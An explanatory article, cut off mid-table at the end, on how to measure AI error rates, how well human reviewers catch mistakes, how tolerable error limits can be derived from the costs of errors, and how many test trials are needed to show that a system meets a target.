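# Acceptable error rates for AI systems and how well human review catches their mistakes

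## Error rates and human review: the basic terms

An error rate is the share of a system's outputs that are wrong, or the number of mistakes per unit of use, such as a mile of driving. AI systems now draft doctors' notes, read scans, drive taxis and write passages of scientific papers, and all of them make mistakes. A system can still be worth using if its mistakes are rare enough given the harm they cause, or if people catch enough of them in time. The tolerable error rate is the highest rate at which using the system for a given purpose remains acceptable. Human review is the step in which a person checks the output and corrects mistakes. Reviewers also make mistakes, so finding out how many errors reach patients, passengers or readers requires measuring the error rates of both the system and its reviewers.

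### What counts as wrong

An error rate is a fraction whose numerator is the number of wrong outputs. To identify them, a scorer compares each output with a reference standard, which is whatever source the scorer treats as true, such as a biopsy result, an answer key, or a second expert's opinion.

Reference standards also contain mistakes, occasionally more than the system being tested. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to recheck 308 apparent model errors on six physics benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with an answer key). The physicists attributed 19 to the model. In 194 cases the question or its answer key was defective, and in 95 the automatic grader had rejected a correct answer. In one of those 95, the model wrote P/(3√6) and the key had the equivalent √6P/18.

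After the physicists dropped the faulty questions from one of these benchmarks, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. It rose because the number of questions fell from 202 to 116, while the number the model got right hardly changed (about 96 before, about 91 after). The physicists had also examined only questions that the model failed, so any faulty questions it passed stayed in.

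Even with a sound reference standard, the scorer has to choose how bad a mistake must be before it counts. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, describe a 2024 pilot of an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. Doctors rated 356 drafts from their own clinics. They had some concern about 32% of the drafts, and found an error with a risk of serious harm in 5.3%. Either figure could be quoted as "the error rate". Both also depend on the doctors having noticed the errors, since their judgement was the only reference standard.

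Studies define errors so differently that their rates are often hard to compare. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on AI summaries of medical text, cites a review of 30 studies in which the rate of hallucination (content that the model made up) ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. The models and tasks also differed, but interpreting any of these rates still requires knowing what the study counted as a hallucination.

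### Out of how many

The denominator is whatever the errors are out of: decisions, documents, patients, miles. Changing it can make the same system look excellent or alarming.

*Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (Menz, Scarfo and colleagues, 2026) tested a scribe that used video as well as sound. Pharmacists wearing camera glasses recorded 100 simulated interviews about the medicines a patient takes, and the scribe had to fill in 2,160 data points, such as the patient's date of birth or the strength of a tablet. It got 46 of them wrong, which is 2% of the data points but nearly one error for every two patients. Excluding patients' personal details, it made 34 errors across 372 listed medicines, or about one for every eleven. For a pharmacist who signs one record per patient, the count per patient is probably the most useful, because the next doctor relies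 on the whole record.

An error rate averaged over many kinds of cases can hide a task on which the system nearly always fails. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested 12 language models on the calculations medical physicists use to work out the radiation dose a treatment machine delivers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered 93.7% of 600 questions correctly. On one type of dose calculation, though, it left out the same distance correction 19 times in 20, which would have given patients 3 to 6.5% too much radiation. Its error rate was 95% on these calculations and about 6% overall, so the overall rate would be of little use to a clinic that mostly does this type of calculation.

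In driving, the usual denominator is distance. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the US totals as about 6.7 million police-reported crashes a year over 3.2 trillion vehicle miles, or roughly 2.1 crashes per million miles. Deaths are far rarer, at about 1.34 per 100 million miles in 2022. That is about one reported crash every half a million miles and one death every 75 million miles, so anyone who claims a car is "safer" has to specify whether they mean fewer crashes or fewer deaths.

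A bare count has no denominator. US companies must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator. Between July 2021 and November 2023, they reported more than 2,400 involving driver-assistance systems and nearly 340 involving fully automated ones. This roughly sevenfold difference doesn't measure relative danger. As *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out, a system that covers more miles has more chances to crash, and several reports may describe one incident. Dividing by miles driven would correct for the difference in mileage, but according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of automated driving systems, mileage is available for only a few operators.

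### False alarms, misses and prevalence

Many systems sort things into two groups, such as ill or well, or faulty or sound, and they can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is when the system flags something that isn't there, and a false negative is when it misses something that is. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly clears. Prevalence is how common the condition is among the people or items examined, and it has a large effect on how likely an alarm is to be correct.

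Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 10,000 people take it, of whom 100 are ill. The test flags 90 of the 100 ill people and misses 10. It also flags a tenth of the 9,900 who are well, which makes 990 false alarms.

| | Ill | Well | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Cleared | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 people who test positive are ill, so someone with a positive result has about an 8% chance of being ill, not 90%. A negative result is very reassuring, since only 10 of the 8,920 people cleared are ill. If half of the 10,000 were ill, the same test, with the same error rates, would flag 4,500 ill people and 500 well ones, and nine in ten positive results would be correct.

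The table also shows why a single error rate is a poor summary of such a test. The test is wrong about 1,000 people out of 10,000, or 10%. A "test" that declared everybody healthy would be wrong about only 100, or 1%, but would be useless. Choosing between two tests therefore requires knowing the rate of each kind of error and judging how much harm each kind does.

The same arithmetic applies to finding mistakes. Nusrat also gave the models a colleague's finished calculations to check, half of which contained a planted error. Shown only the colleague's final result, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna flagged 95% of the wrong ones and 12% of the right ones, so about nine in ten alarms were real. Errors are much rarer in a working clinic. Nusrat estimates that if 1% of calculations were wrong and the models performed as they did in the test, at most 9% of the alarms from the seven weaker checkers would be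 real. For the five strongest, the estimates range widely, from 20% to 100%, because they depend on a handful of false alarms. All 18 of GPT-6 Luna's false alarms came with a wrong replacement figure, so a physicist who followed the advice would have replaced a right number with a wrong one.

### The human baseline

The human baseline is the error or accident rate of people doing the same task under the same conditions. It matters because the alternative to using an AI system is usually to have a person do the work, and people make mistakes too.

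There can be many of those mistakes. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* notes that the records staff already keep in intensive care are prone to error, and that missing data are particularly common. In *Clinical Text Summarization*, a 2023 comparison, people included false statements in their summaries more often than language models adapted to the task did. A hospital that rejected those models because their summaries sometimes contain false statements would have kept the less accurate summaries.

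"The same conditions" is the hard part of the definition. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI, and proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample suits a question about general human ability, but the choice of people has to depend on the use. For reading mammograms, the sensible comparison is a radiologist. Where the conditions can't match, developers should at least report the difference. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, asks them to disclose, for example, that the human experts answered only questions in their own field.

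Driving has the same problem. The national figure of 2.1 crashes per million miles mixes motorways, farm roads and city streets, so it is a poor baseline for a taxi fleet that operates in a few cities. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* cites a better comparison, which found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. But an overall rate leaves out the kind of error. A machine that crashes as often as people do may still fail in situations that any person would handle.

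### Where the person stands

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, defines human oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The definition requires at least one person who actively monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene, but it does not specify when that person acts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) describes the usual division into three positions.

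A person in the loop approves each output before it takes effect, like a doctor who reads and signs every AI-drafted note. This arrangement gives the most control but is the slowest, and when outputs come too fast, the reviewer starts rubber-stamping them. A person on the loop watches the system run and steps in when something looks wrong, like an analyst monitoring a queue of fraud alerts. Most of the work goes through at machine speed, but catching errors depends on the person's attention, which fades. A person over the loop sets the system's objectives and later reviews its results, either as totals or by auditing a sample. One auditor can cover a very large number of decisions this way but will learn late about harm to any individual.

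The EDPS gives most weight to oversight while the system is running, since the operator can still stop an output before it does damage. An audit can't do that, but it can reveal a pattern across thousands of cases that someone approving them one at a time is unlikely to see. Many organisations could use more than one position, and Darapaneni and colleagues recommend choosing by stakes, with an audit for the system as a whole, monitoring for routine cases, and individual approval for cases above some value or involving vulnerable people. Routing is the rule that sends some outputs to a person and lets the others through.

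### Describing how well review works

A person's presence in the workflow is a poor indicator of how many errors that person stops. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine did not flag. The EDPS concludes from this that if an operator accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the process is in effect automated, even if a person gives the final approval.

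Four quantities describe a review step. Coverage is the share of outputs that a person checks. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs shown to reviewers that they identify and correct. A reviewer who notices that a dose is wrong but replaces it with another wrong dose has not caught the error. A department that checks every output has complete coverage, but its catch rate could still be high or low.

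A harmful correction occurs when a reviewer changes a right output into a wrong one. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) explain why harmful corrections have to be measured together with the catch rate. They treat checking AI work as a detection task, in which a hit is an error corrected and a false alarm is a true statement changed. A test that counts only hits rewards indiscriminate changes, since a reviewer who altered every sentence would leave none of the original errors in place.

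The residual error rate is the error rate of the final output, after review. It includes errors that nobody reviewed, errors that a reviewer let through, and errors that a reviewer introduced. It is the only one of these rates that matters directly to the person who receives the output.

### Errors of different weight

A residual error rate of 1% may be trivial in one use and intolerable in another. According to Darapaneni and colleagues, Canada's federal rules on automated decisions sort systems into four levels of impact, based partly on how long the effects last and whether they can be reversed, and require more human involvement at the top level. Under the EDPS's 2026 checklist, oversight should be stricter where the risk to people is high and can be lighter where it is low.

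A wrong film suggestion wastes an evening at worst, and the viewer notices within minutes and picks something else. A missed tumour can kill the patient. It may stay hidden for months or years because a clear result gives patient and doctor a reason to stop looking, and by the time symptoms appear, treatment may no longer work as well. A crash is obvious at once but cannot be undone, so a person who is there to prevent it has seconds to act. A fabricated reference in a scientific paper injures no one directly and can be corrected. Any reader who tries to look it up will discover the problem in a minute or two, but if nobody tries, it stays in the paper and other authors may copy it.

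## Deriving a tolerable error rate from the cost of mistakes

### The break-even rule

The tolerable error rate falls as mistakes do more harm. If each correct output brings a benefit B, each wrong one leaves the user worse off by L, and a share e of the outputs is wrong, the average gain per output is (1 − e)B − eL. This is positive when e is below B/(B + L), which is roughly B/L when L is much larger than B.

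Suppose a tool that drafts letters saves a company $5 of staff time per letter. If a wrong letter costs $500 to put right, the company breaks even at an error rate of about 1%, because one mistake wipes out the savings on a hundred letters. If a wrong letter costs $50,000, perhaps because it misstates the terms of a contract, the break-even rate falls to 0.01%, or one letter in 10,000. The company gains nothing by breaking even, so it would want the actual error rate to be well below this.

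This assumes that the staff would have made no mistakes themselves. If they get a share h of the letters wrong, the tool is worth using while e is below about h + B/L. If staff get 3% wrong, the tool could get up to about 4% wrong when a mistake costs $500, but only 3.01% when it costs $50,000. A tool that saves money can therefore be somewhat less accurate than the staff it replaces when mistakes cost little, but it has to be almost as accurate when they cost a lot.

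Only errors in letters that are sent do this damage, so e here is the residual error rate, meaning the rate after any review. Suppose the company pays a reviewer $2 per letter to check the drafts. The benefit falls from $5 to $3 per letter, and the residual limit (at $500 a mistake) falls from 1% to 0.6%. But if the reviewer catches 80% of the errors, the tool can be wrong 3% of the time. If the reviewer catches only half, the tool can be wrong 1.2% of the time, barely more than the 1% allowed without review. If the reviewer catches less than 40%, paying for review lowers the error rate that the company can tolerate from the tool.

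### When false alarms and misses cost different amounts

A single L is too crude for a system that can produce both false positives and false negatives. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive, C_FN the cost of a false negative, and p the probability that a patient is ill. Treating the patient has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Treatment has the lower expected cost when p exceeds C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN).

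If missing the illness is nine times as bad as treating a healthy person, the doctor should treat when the probability of illness is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%, and the doctor should treat even a patient who is 98% likely to be well. A sensible threshold can therefore produce a high rate of false alarms.

Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced decision curve analysis in 2006 to judge medical tests on this basis. It gives a test credit for each true case it finds and subtracts something for each false alarm:

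Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here n is the number of people tested, TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, and t is the threshold at which the doctor would act. The weight t/(1 − t) equals C_FP/C_FN, so at a threshold of 10% each false positive offsets one ninth of a true positive.

In the earlier example of 10,000 people, the test found 90 of the 100 who were ill and raised 990 false alarms. Its net benefit, in found cases per 10,000 people, depends heavily on the threshold:

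| Threshold | Treat those flagged | Treat everyone | Treat no one |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 89 | 90 | 0 |
| 1% | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −20 | −1,000 | 0 |

The test is the best option at any threshold between about 0.11%, the chance of being ill after a negative result, and 8.3%, the chance after a positive one. At a threshold of 10%, following the test is worse than ignoring it. At 0.1%, a miss is so much worse than a false alarm that treating everybody without testing is slightly better than following the test.

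Decision curves make the method practical by plotting net benefit across the whole range of thresholds. One doctor may think a missed case is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, while another may think it is 200 times as bad. Their thresholds are 4.8% and 0.5%, so both should use this test, and they don't need to agree on the ratio.

### Fixed limits by severity

Engineers who build aircraft or chemical plants rarely put a price on each accident. They sort failures by severity and set a maximum frequency for each class. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this for the systems on large aircraft, and the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives these limits, each an order of magnitude and not a sharp line:

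| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---:|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress or injuries among passengers | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from Concorde. British regulators wanted it to have no more than one catastrophic failure of any kind in 10 million flight hours. Checking every hazard against a shared total was impractical, so they assumed that there were at most 100 ways for such a failure to occur and gave each a hundredth of the total. If there had been 300, an aircraft could have met every individual limit and still failed three times as often as the overall target allowed. Anyone who splits a tolerable error rate among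 the parts of an AI system also risks undercounting the ways it can fail.

The FAA also requires more than a low calculated probability. It doesn't allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however improbable engineers calculate that failure to be, and it doesn't accept a calculated probability of one in a billion if experience suggests that the failure can happen. The break-even rule, by contrast, allows any failure if its probability is low enough.

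Functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with protective equipment, uses four safety integrity levels defined in the international standard IEC 61508. Engineers Ireland lists the failure rates allowed at each level. Level 1 equipment may fail dangerously once in every 100,000 to one million hours, and each level after that is ten times stricter. For equipment that acts only in an emergency, the limit is based on how often it fails when needed, which at level 3 is between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 times.

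To choose a level, an engineer works backwards from how often an accident would be tolerable. Suppose a reactor overheats once in ten years, and its owner would tolerate an explosion once in 20,000 years. The shutdown system can then fail at most once in 2,000 demands, which puts it in level 3. A person who checks AI output serves the same protective function, and each wrong output is a demand. To match level 3, a reviewer would need to catch more than 99.9% of wrong outputs.

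### Four principles that can disagree

Someone still has to decide that an explosion every 20,000 years is tolerable. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) notes that engineers of automated vehicles define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and that "unreasonable" means unacceptable by society's moral standards. That definition rules out promising zero risk, but it doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable.

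Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, describe four ways to get one, all of which appear in ISO 21448, a standard on hazards from vehicle systems that work as designed but misjudge a situation:

- ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable): the developer keeps reducing the risk until the next improvement would cost far more than the safety it buys. This calls for a study of what further measures are feasible.
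- GAMAB (from the French for "overall at least as good"): the new system must be no more dangerous than comparable systems already in use.
- MEM (minimum endogenous mortality): the system may add only a fixed amount to anyone's yearly risk of death. European railway engineers start from the death rate of the safest age group, children of 5 to 15, at about 2 in 10,000 a year, and allow one system to add about a twentieth of that, or 1 in 100,000.
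- Positive risk balance: the system must prevent more harm than it causes.

A hypothetical example shows how far apart they can be. Suppose human-driven taxis kill 12 passengers per billion miles. A company proposes driverless taxis that would kill 8, while a competitor's driverless taxis already kill 6. A regular passenger rides 5,000 miles a year. The company could lower its rate to 6 by adding a sensor that costs half a cent per mile.

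| Principle | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | 8 deaths against 12 with human drivers | Pass |
| GAMAB | 8 deaths against 6 with the competitor | Fail |
| ALARP | The sensor costs $2.5 million per death prevented | Fail until fitted |
| MEM | 4 in 100,000 a year against a limit of 1 in 100,000 | Fail |

US agencies usually value a life saved at more than $10 million, so the company would struggle to call the sensor unreasonable. With the sensor, the taxis pass every test except MEM, because a regular passenger's risk is still above MEM's ceiling, at 3 in 100,000. Human-driven taxis would fail MEM by more, at 6 in 100,000, so a regulator who applied the ceiling only to new technology would keep people in the more dangerous cars. Someone who rode 1,000 miles a year would be within the ceiling even without the sensor.

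The choice of comparison matters as much as the choice of principle. The ISO standard gives the example of automatic emergency braking, which sometimes brakes for no reason and may cause a rear-end collision. It requires false braking to be no more frequent than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. If drivers in some country cover a trillion kilometres a year and have 500,000 such collisions, the limit is one false braking per 2 million kilometres, or one per 4 million with a safety factor of two. Betschinske and colleagues read this as a positive risk balance. They point out that the limit is too strict because many false brakings cause no collision, and too lenient because it offsets false brakings against all human rear-end collisions, including those the system can't prevent.

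### Who sets the costs and who bears them

The company with the letter-writing tool counted $500 per mistake because that is what it pays. If the customer who receives the wrong letter loses another $4,500, the limit should be about 0.1%, a tenth of what the company calculated, and the company couldn't detect this error from the formula alone.

Even people who try to count every cost of a mistake disagree about how much each cost matters, depending on which mistakes affect them. A landlord wants a credit score that catches every defaulter, while a reliable tenant wants one that never raises a false alarm. Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021), in *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring*, asked a representative sample of 3,086 people in Germany how many errors they would accept in decisions such as credit scoring and hiring. Those who had been unemployed in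 the past ten years were more willing to let a hiring algorithm pass unsuitable applicants.

On credit, the average answers imply that out of 1,000 people, the system should catch 20 of the 21 who will default and may wrongly flag 58 of the 979 who won't. Nearly three reliable customers would be turned away for each defaulter caught. About 98% of Germans don't default and can only lose from false alarms, yet the respondents tolerated more false alarms than misses. Rebitschek and colleagues suggest they may have been worried about the economy. The respondents may also not have realized how many people a 6% false alarm rate would wrongly flag when only 2% default.

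Experience with a system also changes how staff weigh false positives against misses. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, an evaluation of chest X-ray software in Britain's National Health Service, interviewed radiologists and radiographers before and after they used it. They said beforehand that they would rather have false positives than misses, but after using the software they found it oversensitive, and few thought that acceptable. A hospital that set its cost ratio by asking staff in advance would have given too little weight to false positives.

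It is also unclear whether the harms can be added up at all. Suppose a tool saves five minutes for each of 100,000 patients, or about 8,300 hours in total, but kills one patient who would have lived another 30 years. The time saved is a little under a year, far less than the time lost. With enough extra patients, the time saved would exceed the time lost, but many people would still find the trade repugnant, since nobody who gained five minutes gained anything comparable to what the dead patient lost. Still, some trade of this kind is hard to avoid. Loba and colleagues observe that choosing how fast an automated vehicle drives already trades people's mobility against their physical safety.

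Totaling the harm also hides who gets hurt. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, the safety researcher Koopman calls a net reduction in harm only the starting point. A fleet that killed ten fewer passengers but five more pedestrians would have a positive risk balance, yet pedestrians would have good reason to object.

An overall error rate can hide a much higher rate in one group. Suppose a diagnostic system is wrong for 10% of patients in a group that makes up 5% of the total, and for 1% of all other patients. Its overall error rate is 1.45%, which meets a 2% limit, but its rate for that group is five times the limit. Applying the limit to each group or situation as well as to the total would expose the problem. Loba and colleagues propose this approach for vehicles, with "global" criteria for average performance and separate criteria for particular scenarios.

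### What people say they would tolerate

One way to choose a limit is to ask the people affected. When a Copenhagen hospital began using an AI system to diagnose knee osteoarthritis from X-rays, the system misclassified the first patient, and the team realised they didn't know how many mistakes would be too many. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) report in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* that they then polled the radiology department, including secretaries, at a morning meeting. On average, 44 staff would accept errors in 11.3% of knee reports by people and 6.8% of those by AI.

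This is thin evidence for a general double standard, because it comes from an informal phone poll in one department and everyone answered the question about people first. The team also excluded a 45th respondent, who would have accepted an error rate of 30% from people and 80% from AI. Including that answer, the averages are about 11.7% for people and 8.4% for AI. More strikingly, neither the AI nor human readers would have met the limit for AI. Measured against expert readings, the AI had been wrong 13% of the time in an earlier test and human readers 10–14%.

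Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study, *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, which is the closest thing to a replication. They posted questionnaires to random samples of 500 doctors and 500 other adults in Sweden, and 45% of the doctors and 31% of the other adults replied. In one scenario, a nurse assessing chest pain correctly refers 84 of 100 real emergencies. Doctors required an AI to refer 95, and the public required all 100. The nurse also refers 66 of 100 patients who don't need it, and both groups wanted the AI to cut that to 50. Answers to the other two scenarios followed a similar pattern.

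But Arvidsson and colleagues told people how well humans do and then asked what an AI should achieve. Someone who thinks the nurse misses too many emergencies would give the same answer as someone who holds machines to a higher standard. Rebitschek and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning each person to answer about either algorithms or human experts, and found no consistent difference. Respondents accepted error rates of about 5–7% from algorithms. Those over 29 were slightly more lenient with people, while younger respondents were more lenient with algorithms. Much of the apparent double standard may come from presenting the human and the machine together.

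Professionals also disagree about how well AI should perform. In *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, 64% wanted AI to outperform the average specialist at screening, and 80% wanted this when it supports a diagnosis. Yet 48% of the cardiologists in *Artificial intelligence adoption in French cardiovascular care* would accept an AI comparable to the average clinician.

With cars, small differences around human performance seem to matter a great deal. Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues explain that British law requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as a careful and competent driver. In a survey described in DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, only 3.7% of respondents would use a vehicle slightly less safe than such a driver, while 36.8% would use one equally safe, 56.5% one slightly safer, and three in four one much safer.

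Patients may care more about whether anyone checks for mistakes than about who makes them. Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026), in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, had 181 readers of a British eye charity's newsletter rank different ways of reading retinal scans. The error rate and the presence of a second reader each accounted for about a third of their preferences, while whether the first reader was human or AI accounted for only 11%. On average scores, a 20% error rate with a human check ranked above a 5% error rate with no check. That ranking is reasonable if the checker catches more than three-quarters of the errors, but the respondents had no way of knowing whether a checker would.

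### Should machines have to meet a stricter standard?

A good reason to set a stricter error limit for AI than for people is that an AI system repeats its mistakes. The Swedish women interviewed in *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* were much more forgiving of a cancer missed by a radiologist than of one missed by AI, mostly because they saw making mistakes as human. Two of them argued, more convincingly, that one radiologist can miss only a few cancers in a day, while a fault in the AI would be systematic.

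Suppose 100 radiologists each read the scans of 1,000 women with cancer and miss 1%, for 1,000 misses in all. If one of them is really missing 10%, there are 90 more misses. If a single AI reads all 100,000 scans and its true rate is 10% instead of 1%, there are 9,000 more. The expected rate may be the same for the AI and the radiologists, but being wrong about it leads to a hundred times as many extra misses with the AI. This supports a safety margin for as long as the rate is uncertain. A fault in the AI can be repaired everywhere at once, but only if someone notices it. Lenskjold and colleagues note that approved medical AI in the US is usually "locked" and gives the same answer on day 100 as on day one, so it won't correct itself.

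Machines also make mistakes that people find bizarre. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) asked participants to rate an AI that looks for people on railway tracks. Its rating fell by 28.8 points when it missed people in plausible ways, and by another 12.3 when the misses were implausible. The extra penalty is irrational if only the harm to the person on the track matters, because that harm is the same either way. But an implausible miss is also a warning that the system doesn't recognise people in the way its developers assumed, and that its measured error rate may not hold on other stretches of line.

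Waiting for a lower error rate also does harm when the available system is already safer than people. The security expert Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes a neurosurgeon who compares driverless cars to a drug so effective that doctors stop the trial early, and who cites more than 39,000 US road deaths in a year. If driverless cars replaced all human drivers and caused 20% fewer deaths, they would prevent about 7,800 deaths a year. A regulator who held out for an 80% reduction would fail to prevent those deaths in each year of delay. The actual loss would be smaller because fleets grow slowly, and a stricter requirement might speed up improvement. The regulator should still be able to say what the delay is expected to achieve.

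A stricter error limit for AI is useful when it allows for uncertainty or shared faults. Setting one just because the mistake came from a machine adds no benefit and can leave patients relying on people who don't meet that limit either. Lenskjold and colleagues conclude that AI doesn't necessarily need a lower error rate than people if it keeps to a reasonable standard and relieves an understaffed department. In their hospital, holding the AI to a 6.8% error rate would have meant sending the X-rays back to human readers, who are wrong 10–14% of the time.

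## Testing whether a system meets its target

A target error rate is of little use unless someone can show that a system meets it. Suppose a hospital will tolerate one serious error in 1,000 notes, and a supplier promises to meet that rate. The hospital checks 100 notes and finds no serious errors. This is weak evidence that the system meets the target, because a system with ten times the permitted error rate would still produce 100 notes without a serious error more than a third of the time.

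### How many clean trials are enough

If a system gets a share p of its outputs wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that n outputs are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a system that is wrong 1% of the time, this chance is 37% for 100 outputs, 13% for 200 and 5% for 300. A system with an error rate of 1% or more would therefore get 300 outputs all correct at most about 5% of the time. If a tester checks 300 outputs and finds no errors, the result supports an error rate below 1% at 95% confidence.

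To find the number of clean trials for any target, set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 1 − C, where C is the confidence level, and solve for n:

n = ln(1 − C)/ln(1 − p)

At 95% confidence, this gives 299 trials for a 1% target and 2,995 for a 0.1% target. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, so n is about 3/p. By this approximation, known as the rule of three, finding no errors in n trials supports an error rate below 3/n. The company that allows only one wrong contract letter in 10,000 would have to check about 30,000 letters without finding a mistake.

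A confidence level of 95% means that a system with an error rate of exactly 1% would pass one time in twenty, not that a system that passes has a 95% chance of meeting the target. If 100 suppliers submitted systems with that error rate, about five would pass. A developer who tests 20 versions and reports only the successful test has given almost no evidence that the system meets the target.

### When the test finds an error

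If the tester finds one error in 300 trials, they can no longer rule out a true error rate of 1% with 95% confidence, even though the observed rate is only 0.33%. When the true error rate p is small, the number of errors in n trials roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ = np, and the chance of seeing at most one error is e^(−λ)(1 + λ). This chance falls to 5% when λ is 4.74, so the upper bound on the error rate is 4.74/n instead of the 3/n given by the rule of three. With two errors, it is 6.30/n.

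| Errors found | Highest rate not ruled out by 300 trials | Trials needed to support 1% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.0% | 300 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 474 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 630 |

Betschinske and colleagues warn against extending a failed test, for example by running 300 trials, finding one error and continuing to 474, because this gives a bad system a second chance to pass. A system with a 1% error rate would pass the extended test 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. The tester has to choose the number of trials and the number of permitted errors in advance, or use a sequential test, which allows for repeated looks at the results.

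### Deaths per mile

Showing that a rare failure is rare enough takes an enormous number of trials. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the US research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google's fleet (now Waymo) had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles.

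That was the easiest version of the problem. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet would have to drive to measure its rate to within 20%, or to have an 80% chance of proving itself better than human drivers if it really was 20% better:

| Miles needed to show that the fleet's rate | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| is no higher than the human rate, with no events | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
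| is within 20% of the estimate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| is lower than the human rate, if it is 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

They concluded that developers could not prove by test-driving alone, before selling the cars, that the cars were no more deadly than human drivers.

Fleets have since covered the distance, but with paying passengers on board. Waymo counted 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026) quotes the head of its parent company, Alphabet, as putting the total above 300 million in October. But one death in a crash involving the fleet, whoever was at fault, raises the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and two raise it to about 580 million. The death rate for human drivers also changes. It was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 and 1.34 in 2022,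 and showing that a fleet matches the 2022 rate would take only 224 million miles without a death.

Quartz (2026) put Waymo's total at just over 220 million miles at the end of March. The fleet was adding about 50 million miles a quarter, and at that pace it would need more than 50 years to reach 11 billion. But a large improvement is much easier to prove than a small one. A fleet that killed 80% fewer people per mile than human drivers would have about an 87% chance of passing a 580-million-mile test that allows at most two deaths.

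### Looking for errors among accepted outputs

Once a system is in use, people tend to check what it flags and ignore what it passes, so nobody finds the errors it misses. Reviewers can find such errors by checking a random sample of the outputs it passed. Lawyers who use software to search for relevant documents call this an elusion test.

Suppose a system screens 10,000 insurance claims for mistakes. It flags 500, of which 200 contain mistakes, and accepts the other 9,500. An auditor rechecks 300 of the accepted claims and finds mistakes in three, or 1%, which suggests that the system missed about 95. Its sensitivity would then be 200 out of 295, or 68%.

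If the auditor had found no mistakes, the rule of three would still allow an error rate of up to 1% among accepted claims, so the same 95 misses would remain possible. A system that misses nearly a third of all mistakes could therefore still produce a clean sample of 300. To rule out even ten misses, the auditor would have to recheck about 2,500 accepted claims, a quarter of the total, and find no mistakes.

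An auditor can use the same method to measure how many errors human reviewers miss, by sampling claims they have approved. The auditor should not know what the system or the reviewer decided, because knowing that a claim has already passed may make them less critical of it. Planting known errors among the claims also tests reviewers, but it doesn't show how many real errors there are.

### Passing or failing a batch

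Acceptance sampling is a method for deciding whether to accept a shipment of parts without inspecting every one. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed it at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s. The buyer draws a random sample from each batch and accepts the batch if the sample contains no more than a set number of defects.

The size of the sample matters as much to an honest supplier as to the buyer. The table compares three plans, all of which pass a batch with a 1% error rate only 5% of the time:

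| True error rate | 300 checked, no errors allowed | 630 checked, 2 allowed | 1,700 checked, 10 allowed |
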